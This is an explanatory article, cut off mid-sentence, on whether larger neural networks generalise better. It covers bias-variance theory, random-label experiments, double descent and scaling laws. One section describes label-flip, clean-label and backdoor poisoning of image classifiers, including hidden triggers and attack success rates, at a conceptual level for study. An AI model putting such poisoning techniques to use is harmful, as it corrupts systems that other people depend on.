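# Do larger neural networks generalise better? The clean-data rule and its failures under poisoned and adversarial training data

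## What do network size, generalisation and adversarial data mean?

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using a collection of labelled examples, called the training set. The usual method is stochastic gradient descent, which takes a few examples at a time and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on them. A network generalises if it also gives correct answers on examples outside the training set.

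Statistical theory long suggested that a network with too many weights would memorise its training examples and do badly on new ones. Experiments from 2014 onwards, mostly on clean data, found that larger networks often did better, and many researchers came to treat this as a general rule. Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, deliberately corrupted the training data and reported that accuracy on clean test images eventually fell as networks widened.

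Papers on this subject often use two image datasets. MNIST has 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, 60,000 of them for training. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. Clean test error is the share of fresh, unmodified examples it gets wrong, whatever data it was trained on. Neal (2019) gives the standard notation in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*. For a predictor h and a measure of error ℓ, the true risk R(h) is the average of ℓ(h(x), y) over every input x and label y that the data source could produce. The training error R̂(h) is the same average over the training examples. Researchers can't compute R(h) directly because the source is unknown, so they estimate it on examples kept out of training. The generalisation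 gap is R(h) − R̂(h), or test error minus training error.

The gap and the test error can move in opposite directions. Suppose a small network gets 10% of its training examples and 12% of the test examples wrong, a gap of 2 points. A larger network has a training error of 0% and a test error of 8%. Its gap is 8 points, but it is the better classifier. A network that answers "seven" to every picture in a balanced set of ten digits has no gap, because its error is 90% on both the training and test sets.

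*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) uses "generalization error" for the gap between training and test error, whereas Wang and colleagues use it for the test error itself. The two quantities are equal when training error is zero, but they can differ widely when the training data contain wrong labels. If a tenth of the labels are false and a network fits only the correct ones, its training error is 10%. Its clean test error might be 3%, which would make the gap negative. Clean test error is therefore the safer quantity to compare across network sizes.

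### Width, parameters and interpolation

Width is the number of units in a hidden layer, the layer between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function, most commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2014) counts H(d + k) weights in a network with d inputs, one hidden layer of H units and k outputs, so doubling the width doubles the parameter count.

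A network is overparameterised when it has more trainable parameters than training examples. Zhang and colleagues trained one network with 1,649,402 parameters on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, or about 33 parameters per image. Interpolation means fitting every training example exactly, including those with wrong labels, and the interpolation threshold is the smallest size at which a network can do this. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, placed the threshold near the number of examples times the number of outputs. For their 4,000 MNIST images and ten classes, this is 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units.

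Overparameterisation and interpolation often go together, but neither implies the other. Neyshabur and colleagues reached zero training error on 50,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 100 pixels each, using a network with 32 hidden units, which by their formula has 3,520 weights. One likely reason is that classification is easier than an exact numerical fit, since the correct output only has to exceed the other nine.

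### The classical expectation: a U-shaped curve

The traditional argument against very large models splits a model's excess error into two parts. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) writes the split as

R(f_n) − R(f_Bayes) = [R(f_n) − R(f_F)] + [R(f_F) − R(f_Bayes)].

Here f_Bayes is the best possible predictor, f_F is the best one that the chosen kind of model can represent, and f_n is the one that training on n examples produces. The last bracket is the approximation error, which falls as the model grows because a larger model can represent more functions. The bracket before it is the estimation error, which comes from picking a function using limited data. According to traditional theory, it rises with size because a richer model offers more functions that match the sample by accident. On this view, adding the two errors gives a test error that falls at first, reaches a minimum at the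 best model size, and then rises.

Statisticians often explain the same idea in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the distance between the truth and the average prediction over many possible training sets, and variance is the scatter of predictions around that average. Neal points out that these resemble approximation and estimation error but are not identical to them. In 1992 Geman and colleagues popularised the claim that low bias comes with high variance. They measured clear U-shaped curves for two older methods, nearest-neighbour prediction and kernel regression. For neural networks, the variance fell at the largest widths, which they attributed to convergence problems and early stopping.

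Theory lent the U-curve support through upper bounds. One that Neal reproduces covers a model that can represent a finite number |H| of functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, every one of those functions satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √[(log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2m].

The bound grows with the size of the model, but it can be very loose. If each weight is stored in 32 bits, the network of 3,520 weights above can represent at most 2^112,640 functions. With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is then about 0.88, so the theorem allows a network with no training errors to fail on 88% of new images. With ten times as many weights, the square root passes 1 and the theorem no longer limits the error rate. The error can fall even as its upper limit rises, and Neal objects on these grounds to treating such bounds as evidence for the U-curve in neural networks.

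### Wrong data by accident and by design

Real data sets contain mistakes, which researchers imitate with random label noise. Zhang and colleagues replaced each image's label, with probability p, with one drawn uniformly from all the classes. With ten classes, p = 0.2 makes 18% of the labels wrong, because a tenth of the random labels are correct by chance.

Data poisoning is deliberate corruption of the training data by an adversary, who can choose where the errors fall. That choice matters even when the number of errors is the same. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) describes 2011 work in which Biggio and colleagues flipped labels, both at random and by design, to attack a support vector machine, an older type of classifier. Flipping a well-chosen subset of labels did damage even where the training method was supposed to be robust.

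Researchers sort attacks partly by what the attacker alters:

- A label-flip attack changes labels and leaves the inputs alone. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) links its effect to overfitting: networks fit false labels as well as true ones.
- A clean-label attack perturbs the inputs, often too slightly for a person to notice, and leaves the labels unchanged. An inspector who checks each picture against its label finds nothing wrong.
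- A backdoor attack plants a behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a small patch in the corner of an image. The network classifies ordinary images correctly and sends triggered ones to a class of the attacker's choice. Some backdoor attacks are also clean-label.

Wang and colleagues use "label-flip attack" to mean reversing each label in a two-class problem independently with a fixed probability β. Statistically this is random noise, so their results are weak evidence about an adversary who picks the most damaging labels. For clean-label attacks, they track two budgets: B, the largest change to any single input, and S, the sum of all the changes. Changing 100 images by 1 unit each and changing 10,000 images by 0.01 units each both give S = 100, but B is 100 times larger in the first case.

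Attacks also differ in purpose. An indiscriminate attack is meant to make the model worse on test examples in general, so it has to change the model substantially, as *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) observes. A targeted attack changes the prediction on a few chosen cases, such as by making a filter let one particular file through. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, calls the indiscriminate kind "availability poisoning" and notes that ordinary accuracy figures usually reveal it. A backdoor or targeted attack can leave those figures almost unchanged.

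Adversarial training is a defence, despite the similar name. It answers a different threat, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and perturbs the inputs to a finished model until it misclassifies them. The defender prepares for this by perturbing the training inputs in advance. At each step of training, the defender looks for the change within a set radius ε that most increases the current network's error, and then trains the network to give the correct label anyway:

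minimise over the weights w the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_w(x + δ), y).

Adversarial training resembles clean-label poisoning in that both pair a shifted input x + δ with its original label. In poisoning, an attacker picks δ so that the trained network will fail on normal inputs, whereas in adversarial training the defender picks δ so that the network will withstand later attacks. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on clean data, according to Vassilev and colleagues.

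### Four yardsticks

Whether a larger network copes better with adversarial data depends on the measure. Four recur in the experiments:

- Clean test error after poisoning is the error on unmodified examples of a network that learned from corrupted data.
- Degradation is the amount by which that error exceeds the error of a network of the same size that learned from clean data.
- Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted.
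- Robust error is the error on test inputs that an adversary has perturbed within a set radius.

The figures below are invented, but each could come from an ordinary experiment.

| Measure | Small network | Large network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean test error, clean training data | 10% | 5% |
| Clean test error, poisoned training data | 14% | 12% |
| Degradation | 4 points | 7 points |
| Attack success rate | 40% | 90% |
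| Robust error | 60% | 50% |

The large network is still more accurate than the small one after poisoning, although its accuracy has fallen further. Someone choosing a network for a data set of doubtful quality would pick the large one, unless they were worried about a hidden trigger, because the attacker succeeds with it more than twice as often. A claim that size makes poisoning worse may mean only that the large network's accuracy advantage has shrunk. The stronger claim, that the large network ends up with the higher clean test error, requires comparing the two networks after poisoning.

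### The lazy regime, random features and ridge regularisation

Theorists rarely analyse practical networks directly, and much of their work on width assumes the lazy regime, in which a very wide network stays near its starting weights w₀ and behaves like a linear model in fixed features. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) showed that this behaviour comes from how the network's output is scaled, not from width alone. If the output is a sum over m smooth hidden units times a factor α, the paper's measure of departure from linearity is at most of order 1/√m + 1/(mα). With α = 1/√m, the scaling that Wang and colleagues use in their theory, both terms vanish as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term does not shrink, and the network can go on learning new features at any width. Practical networks are probably closer to this feature-learning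 case, as *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) argues, and Chizat and colleagues' image networks lost accuracy when trained lazily. A theorem about lazy networks is therefore weak evidence about practical ones until experiments support it.

The random features model is simpler still. It is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and fixed, so only the last layer is trained. Its prediction is h(x) = a₁φ(x; v₁) + … + a_Nφ(x; v_N), where the v's are drawn at random and the a's are trained. Because the problem is linear in the a's, theorists can calculate the test error at each width N instead of only bounding it. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (2022) calls the random features model the "go-to model" for studying how error changes with size. However, the model never learns features of its own.

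Ridge regularisation, usually called weight decay in neural networks, adds a penalty to the training error equal to λ times the sum of the squared weights. Suppose a model has a single weight a, which is also its prediction for an example labelled 1. Training then minimises (1 − a)² + λa², and the solution is a = 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 0 the model reproduces the label exactly, and with λ = 1 it predicts 1/2. The penalty therefore limits the harm from a false label but reduces accuracy when the label is true. The best λ can differ from one width to another, so if an experiment widens the network while holding λ fixed, an error caused by a poorly tuned λ may look like an effect of size.

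## What did Neyshabur et al. and Zhang et al. show?

The U-shaped curve implies that if networks of increasing width are trained on the same data, the test error should begin to rise at some width. Neyshabur and colleagues tested this in 2014 and did not find the rise. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues kept the size of the networks fixed and changed the labels instead. Researchers often cite the two papers together as evidence that larger networks generalise better, but only the 2014 paper compared networks of different widths.

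### Widening a network that already fits its data

Neyshabur and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units on MNIST and CIFAR-10, after shrinking every image to 100 pixels. They used 50,000 training images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. They used no explicit regularisation, such as weight decay or dropout (switching off random units during training), and ran stochastic gradient descent until the network fitted the training set completely. The usual training loss approaches zero but never reaches it, because a network can always become slightly more confident, so they altered the loss to be exactly zero once the correct class's score exceeds the others by a wide margin.

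On MNIST, test error kept falling as the network grew beyond the 32 units needed for zero training error. On the traditional account, the extra units could only add estimation error, because they could not improve the fit to the training data.

The 32-unit network has about one weight for every 14 training images. Each hidden unit adds 110 weights, so the weights don't outnumber the images until the network has 455 units. The improvement therefore began long before the networks were overparameterised. For networks with more weights than examples, Neyshabur and colleagues claim only that the error "does not go up".

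### Three checks on smaller training sets

A larger network might do better only because its approximation error keeps falling with width after the training error has reached zero. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues built "censored" data sets. They trained a small network, with 4 hidden units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, on all the images, including the test images. They then changed every label to match the small network's prediction. Any network at least as wide as the small one can represent the new labels perfectly, so its approximation error is zero. The test error still fell with width after the training error had reached zero, so the fall must have come from the estimation error, which should rise with width according to traditional theory.

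Neyshabur and colleagues also tried to force overfitting by randomly changing 5% of the censored labels. The wide networks fit the false labels, reaching zero training error, but showed no significant overfitting, and test error kept falling as the networks widened further. Of all the results in the two papers, this one bears most directly on corrupted data, and it favours larger networks. The test was mild, however, because only about 100 of the 2,000 labels in each training set were changed, and those were chosen at random. Later experiments with heavier noise produced different curves.

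In the remaining check, they added weight decay and chose its strength by the error on separate validation images. This lowered the test error slightly, and larger networks still did better than smaller ones.

All three checks used 2,000 training images and averaged the results over five runs. On MNIST, networks with 19 or more hidden units have more weights than training examples, so most of the networks that fitted the data were probably overparameterised. Neyshabur and colleagues also replaced stochastic gradient descent with a method that uses the whole training set at every step, and saw almost the same behaviour, so the random order of the examples is unlikely to be the cause.

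### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues adapted the randomisation test from statistics. They trained a network on real data, then trained the same network with the same settings on a copy with random labels in place of the true ones, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Because the labels in the copy are unrelated to the images, a network can reach a low training error only by memorising them, and it can do no better than guess on new images.

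Zhang et al. used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of their networks were small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks and detect the same local patterns anywhere in an image. Others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for training without random cropping, which crops each image differently every time the network sees it.

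| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, weight decay on | Test accuracy, weight decay off | Training accuracy on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 86.03% | 85.75% | 100.0% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 77.36% | 76.07% | 99.82% |
| MLP, three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 100.0% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.39% | 50.51% | 99.34% |

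After training on random labels, every network scored about 10% on test images, the same as guessing. Training took longer than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, although Zhang and colleagues had not retuned any of its settings. The CIFAR-10 networks could even fit images of pure noise.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of random labels in CIFAR-10 from none to all. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level, and the test error rose steadily towards 90% as the share increased. At intermediate levels, the networks still learned something from the remaining true labels. These results show that false labels harm a network of a given size, but not whether the harm is greater or smaller in a larger network, because each network's size stayed the same. In their noise test,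 Neyshabur and colleagues instead fixed the share of false labels and varied the width.

Explicit regularisation might explain why such networks don't overfit, so Zhang and colleagues trained networks without it. On CIFAR-10, Inception's test accuracy was 89.05% with random cropping and weight decay, and 85.75% with neither. The drop was much larger on ImageNet, from 77.84% to 59.80%, but this was still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. The networks could therefore generalise without explicit regularisation, though not as well.

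Regularisation also failed to prevent memorisation. With weight decay, the small Inception network still fitted every random CIFAR-10 label, and the ImageNet network fitted 91.18% of its random labels with both dropout and weight decay. But AlexNet failed to converge on random labels with weight decay. Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for good generalisation.

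### Why the classical bounds became vacuous

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a fairly small network can fit any labels at all. For n distinct examples with d inputs each, a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights is enough. The construction computes

c(x) = w₁ max(a·x − b₁, 0) + … + w_n max(a·x − b_n, 0).

The vector a contains d numbers, chosen so that a·x is different for every example x. We sort the examples by a·x and call the sorted values z₁ < z₂ < … < z_n. We then place one threshold b_j just below each z_j, so that b₁ < z₁ < b₂ < z₂ and so on. Hidden unit j outputs zero for every example before example j, so we can choose w₁ to fit the first example, then w₂ to fit the second without changing the output for the first, and so on through all n examples.

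Suppose three examples have values 1, 2 and 3 and labels 1, 0 and 1, and the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The first example requires 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2. The second requires 1.5 × 2 + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6. The third requires 2.5 × 2 − 1.5 × 6 + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 images to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 2,352 inputs. By the formula, a network with 102,352 weights could reproduce any assignment of numbers to the 50,000 training images. The smallest network in the table has almost twelve times as many weights. The theorem guarantees only that suitable weights exist, but the experiments showed that ordinary training can find weights that fit.

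This ability to fit anything undermines two standard measures of a model's capacity. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models H can match random labels:

R̂ₙ(H) = average over σ of max over h in H of (1/n) × [σ₁h(x₁) + … + σ_n h(x_n)].

Each σ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each h(x) is the model's answer, also +1 or −1. If the class contains a matching network for every sequence of signs, the maximum is always 1, and so is the average. A typical bound limits the test error to the training error plus this average plus a small term. The total then exceeds 100%, so the bound is vacuous, meaning that it is true but allows any error rate.

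The VC dimension of a class of models is the largest number of examples on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Bounds that use it include a term of roughly √(VC dimension / n), where n is the number of training examples. If the network can produce every labelling of its training examples, its VC dimension is at least n, so this term is at least 1 and the bound is vacuous too.

The argument applies to bounds that cover every function a network can represent. A bound that covers only the functions that training reaches on real data might still be useful, and many researchers have since looked for one.

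Zhang and colleagues' comparison also counts against size as an explanation for generalisation. Inception scores 85.75% on the test images when it learns from true labels and 9.78% when it learns from random labels. It has the same number of parameters in both cases, so its size can't account for the difference.

### Implicit regularisation: limiting norm instead of size

Many settings of a large network's weights fit its training set, and Neyshabur and colleagues expected most of them to do very badly on new images. Training must therefore favour the better ones. They proposed that it does so through implicit regularisation, a tendency of the training method to end at simple solutions even when the loss contains no penalty for complexity. Their tentative measure of complexity was the norm of the weights, the square root of the sum of their squares.

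A linear model with two weights shows how this can happen. Suppose the model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has the inputs (1, 1) and the label 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the example, including (1, 1) and (10, −8). Stochastic gradient descent changes the weights only by multiples of the input, so if it starts at (0, 0), the only solution it can reach is (1, 1), which has the smallest norm. Zhang and colleagues derived the same result for linear models in general.

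For networks, Neyshabur and colleagues argued by analogy with matrix factorisation. Without the ReLU function, a network with one hidden layer computes y = Wx, where W = VUᵀ, U holds the weights into the hidden units and V holds the weights out of them. Limiting the hidden layer to H units limits the rank of W, the number of independent patterns it combines, to H. The alternative is to leave H free and limit the trace norm,

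‖W‖_tr = min over all U, V with VUᵀ = W of ½(‖U‖² + ‖V‖²),

where ‖U‖² is the sum of the squared entries of U. The rank counts the patterns in W, whereas the trace norm adds up their strengths. A matrix with 100 unrelated patterns of strength 0.01 has rank 100 but a trace norm of only 1. A matrix with one pattern of strength 50 has rank 1 and a trace norm of 50.

Neyshabur and colleagues noted that in matrix factorisation, limiting the norm often suits real data better than limiting the rank, and also makes the best factorisation easier to compute. If something similar holds for ReLU networks, the ideal model is an infinitely wide network with a small norm, and each finite network approximates it. Widening the network improves the approximation, which would explain why the test error falls.

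Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number leaves its contribution to the output unchanged. Neyshabur et al. used this to prove that weight decay on a network with one output amounts to a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the outgoing weights, with the norm of each unit's incoming weights limited to 1. Once there are more hidden units than training examples, the best solution is equivalent to that of an infinitely wide network. The theorem describes the exact minimum of the penalised loss but does not establish how well that solution predicts new examples.

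Later evidence on the role of the norm was mixed. *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, 2017) reports that Gunasekar and colleagues found support for it in matrix factorisation, where gradient descent without a penalty converged to the solution with the smallest trace norm if it started close to zero and took small steps. But Zhang and colleagues found that a small norm did not reliably indicate a small test error. They fitted MNIST exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model in a large set of fixed features, and got a test error of 1.2%. Passing the images through wavelet filters first halved the error to 0.6%, but raised the norm of the solution from about 220 to 390.

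The simple version of the idea also failed to match how ReLU networks behave as they widen. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018) trained networks of many widths and again saw test error keep falling as width grew past the point where the networks fitted their training data. The norm of the hidden layer fell at first but then grew with width, which they attributed to the random starting weights, because a layer with more units starts with more total weight. But the distance between the starting and trained weights shrank as width grew.

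Neyshabur et al. traced this to the individual units. If each of h units moved by an amount proportional to 1/√h, the total distance would stay the same as the network widened. The units moved less than that, so the total fell. From these quantities they derived a capacity measure that decreased with width, unlike the earlier measures they compared it with. They presented it as a potential explanation of the falling error. Their complete bound also contains a term proportional to √(h/m), where m is the number of training examples. This term grows with width, but they suspected it was a by-product of the proof.

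### What the two papers are evidence for

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) states the general rule that "larger models outdo smaller ones in terms of generalization".

The 2014 experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues support the claim that larger networks generalise better, but only for networks with one hidden layer, on two sets of shrunken images, over the widths they tried. They concluded only that size is not the limit on what a network learns, which would also be true if the test error levelled off. By 2018 Neyshabur and colleagues had made the stronger claim that "increasing the model size only helps".

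Zhang and colleagues didn't test a range of widths, so their paper can't support the rule in the same way. It shows that a very large network can generalise well, but not that making a network larger improves its generalisation. The networks in their table differ in design as well as size, and their parameter counts predict accuracy poorly. Without weight decay, the three-layer MLP has the most parameters and scores 52.39%, while AlexNet has about 350,000 fewer and scores 76.07%. The two MLPs are the closest to a size comparison, and the larger one scores about 2 points higher, but it is deeper rather than wider.

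Some later accounts describe the two papers more carefully. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) lists Neyshabur et al. (2014) among earlier works that pointed out the gap between theory and practice, and credits Zhang et al. with sharpening the problem. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) cites Zhang et al. for finding that the same networks can both memorise random labels and generalise from real ones.

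The theorems in the two papers concern the effect of weight decay, the difficulty of learning and the ability to fit a finite sample. Neither paper proves that test error never rises with width. *Why do Larger Models Generalize Better?* (2018) later proved an advantage for larger networks, but only in a simplified task on binary vectors.

Neither paper tests an adversary. The false labels were chosen at random, and only the 5% noise test used them across a range of network widths. Wang and colleagues contrast their U-shaped error curve with "existing results" in which error falls as networks widen, but a rise in error under poisoning would not contradict anything that Neyshabur or Zhang and their colleagues measured.

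In 2021, Zhang and colleagues republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, with a new closing survey. They wrote that fitting every training example, including noisy ones, is "not necessarily at odds with generalization", and cited the newer work on double descent. They were still claiming only that memorising and generalising are compatible, not that a larger network will do better.

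Sanjeev Arora likewise wrote in an accompanying commentary, *Why Don’t Today’s Deep Nets Overfit to Their Training Data?*, that overparameterisation "does not seem to hurt". He added that the proposed measures of a trained network's complexity correlated only weakly with its test performance, and that no one had yet conclusively explained the lack of overfitting. He also described the paper's experiments as training networks of 50 million parameters on 10,000 examples, but the largest CIFAR-10 network in the paper's results has about 1.7 million parameters and was trained on 50,000.

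Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2021 that researchers still could not give a full mathematical explanation of why networks with several non-linear layers generalise. They contrasted this with the 1960s, when researchers could explain why the Perceptron, an early linear classifier, generalised. Those explanations assumed that some linear rule would label every example correctly, including future ones.

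## Why did "larger networks generalise better" become a general rule?

Experiments on shrunken images and networks with one hidden layer are a narrow basis for a general rule, but practitioners had their own reasons to believe it. *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) called "larger models are better" the conventional wisdom among practitioners, although the classical theory behind the U-curve predicted the opposite. Its examples ranged from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Both were large for their time but otherwise had little in common, so the belief rested more on experience with successful systems than on comparisons that changed only the size.

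### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues combined both beliefs in one curve, which they named double descent. As a model grows, its test error first follows the U, rising to a peak near the interpolation threshold. The error then falls again, typically below the lowest point of the U.

The clearest example was a random features model trained on 10,000 MNIST images. Its test error peaked at 10,000 features, one for each image, where the model could not classify digits at all. With more features, its error dropped below that of the best small model, and the infinitely wide version had lower error than every finite one. Test error followed a similar curve for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 MNIST images and for random forests, which average many decision trees.

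A small linear model shows why the error rises so sharply at the threshold. Suppose it has two weights and two training examples, with features (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), and both labels are 1. Only the weights (1, 0) fit both examples. If the second label is wrongly recorded as 1.1, only (0, 1) fits. The prediction for a new input with features (1, −1) then moves from 1 to −1, so an error of 0.1 in one label changes the prediction by 2. This sensitivity to small label errors makes the variance at the threshold very high.

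With a third feature, equal to 0 for the first example and 1 for the second, many settings of the weights fit exactly, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. The same labelling error now moves the weights by a total distance of about 0.1, compared with 1.4 before, because the third weight changes to fit nearly all of the error. In Belkin and colleagues' explanation of the second descent, a wider model has more exact fits, so the smoothest of them can be smoother. When they fitted ten points on a line, the norm of the solution (scaled for width) was about 695 with 40 random ReLU features and about 159 with 4,000.

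Nakkiran and colleagues looked for the same curve in practical networks. They varied the width of ResNet18, a standard image network with 18 layers, and trained each version for 4,000 passes through the data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, test error peaked near the threshold even with the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the original labels produced only a plateau, and adding random false labels turned it into a peak. Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, also showed a peak when trained to translate on 160,000 or 200,000 sentences.

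The position of the peak depended on the training method as well as the parameter count. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore defined effective model complexity as the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no training error. Training for longer raises this number, so a network of fixed size can pass through the peak during training. They conjectured that extra complexity helps when this number is well below or well above the number of training examples, and may help or hurt when the two are close. The conjecture is informal, since they had no precise definition of "well above" and set the limit for "almost no" training error at 10% by rule of thumb.

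The peak breaks the strict rule that test error always falls as a network grows, since here the error rises on clean data. The weaker rule that survived was that once a network is large enough to interpolate, making it larger lowers the test error. The popular version was looser. *Deep Double Descent* (2019), a Windows on Theory blog post on the same work, showed a polynomial of degree 1,000 that passed through every training point and still tracked the true curve closely, and said that in deep learning "larger models are often better".

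People seldom run into the peak in practice. Nakkiran and colleagues found that stopping training at the best moment often removed it, although it remained for ResNets on CIFAR-100. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that early stopping may be why studies of large language models and vision transformers generally don't report double descent.

Many large networks may also never have reached the second descent. Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet might take a billion parameters, more than many ImageNet networks had, and argued that the U-curve described such networks better. If so, these networks improved with size because they were still on the left-hand side of the U, where test error falls. But the estimate looks too high, since Zhang and colleagues had already fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with a much smaller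 network.

Part of the original evidence for double descent is now in doubt. According to *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026), the second descent in Belkin and colleagues' MNIST networks begins exactly where they changed how they set the starting weights, so it may be an artefact of that change. The same paper used one random initialisation throughout on CIFAR data and still found double descent, which suggests that the phenomenon is real even if the MNIST result is an artefact.

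### Exact curves for random features

Experiments can cover only a limited range of widths, but Mei and Montanari (2019), in *The generalization error of random features regression*, calculated the whole test-error curve for one model. The n training inputs are random points on a sphere in d dimensions, and each label is the value of a fixed function plus random noise. The model fits these labels using N random features and a ridge penalty of strength λ. Mei and Montanari proved that as N, n and d grow together with N/d and n/d fixed, the test error converges to an explicit formula. They measured this error against the true function rather than the noisy labels, so it corresponds to clean test error.

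For a linear target function and ReLU features, the error given by the formula peaks at N = n. With λ close to zero, the error falls steadily once N exceeds n. At each fixed λ that Mei and Montanari plotted, the error was lowest in the limit of infinite width, both when the signal was five times as strong as the noise and when it was a fifth as strong. They drew these curves from the formula and did not present the pattern as a theorem covering every setting. With a strong signal, it was best to let the penalty λ shrink to zero and fit the training data almost exactly, while a positive λ was better when the signal was weak. Choosing the best λ at each width removed the peak.

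A network near the threshold can do badly even on clean data, because the peak in test error does not require noise. In simple linear regression, the peak comes entirely from variance, as in the example with two weights. In the random features model, bias peaks as well, and Mei and Montanari found a peak even with no noise in the labels.

Mei and Montanari also proposed a reason why an infinitely wide model needs so little explicit regularisation. The model compares two inputs by averaging the products of their features. Each input is much more similar to itself than to any other, and in the equations for the weights this extra similarity acts roughly like an added ridge penalty. They called the effect self-induced regularisation. It comes from the non-linear part of the features, so an ordinary linear model doesn't have it.

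The best model size therefore depends on the kind of model being analysed, and it need not be infinite even on clean data. Mei and Montanari noted that in linear regression with Gaussian inputs, error is lowest with fewer parameters than examples, unless the theorist assumes that the model leaves out something relevant. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2019) analyses linear models in which error is lowest with more parameters than examples.

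### Guarantees for lazy networks

A second body of theory covers networks whose hidden layer does learn, but only in the lazy regime. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units on a two-class problem. They fixed the outgoing weights at random signs, divided the output by √m and trained the incoming weights by gradient descent.

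Their main assumption is a margin γ. Some infinitely wide lazy network, with weights of limited size, must place almost every example that the data source can produce on the correct side of the boundary by at least γ. Let n be the number of training examples, ε a target for the training loss and δ a bound on the chance of failure, and write

A = √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε).

If m is at least 65,536A²/γ⁸, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ the trained network satisfies

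test error ≤ 2ε + 16A/(γ²√n) + 6√(ln(2/δ)/2n).

The network must have a minimum width, but the bound does not otherwise depend on the width m, so the same guarantee holds at ten or a million times that minimum. There is no maximum width because the weights of each unit move by at most 16A/(γ²√m). A wider network has more units, but the weights of each move less, so the set of functions that training can reach does not become richer in a way that would loosen the bound.

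The required width grows only with the logarithm of n, a large improvement on an earlier proof by Du and colleagues, which covered only training error and needed a width proportional to n⁶. The constants are still enormous. The margin can't exceed 1/2, and even at that value, with n = 50,000, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the required width is about 2.2 billion hidden units. The bound on the test error is then more than 300%. The theorem is informative about how error depends on width and sample size as both grow, but it gives no useful guarantee for a network trained on MNIST.

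The theorem shows that a large enough network is sufficient for a small test error, but not that a larger one is better, even though it sets no maximum width. If the bound is 5% at every width above the minimum, the true error could fall from 4% to 1% as the network widens, or rise from 1% to 4%, and either would satisfy the theorem. Mei and Montanari's formula can distinguish between these cases because it gives the error itself instead of an upper bound, but it applies only to a network that learns no features.

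### Scaling laws

Language models gave the rule its practical force. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, leaving out those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The training text came from web pages linked on Reddit. They measured the loss on held-out text, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually comes next. With plenty of data, the loss followed

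L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076,

where N is the number of parameters. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Developers could now use small training runs to predict how much a larger model would gain. As Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) recount in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the field responded by training larger and larger models.

The law concerns the total number of parameters, so it cannot isolate the effect of width. Kaplan and colleagues found that shape mattered little. A model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers of width 1,600.

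Data also has to grow. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, Kaplan and colleagues fitted

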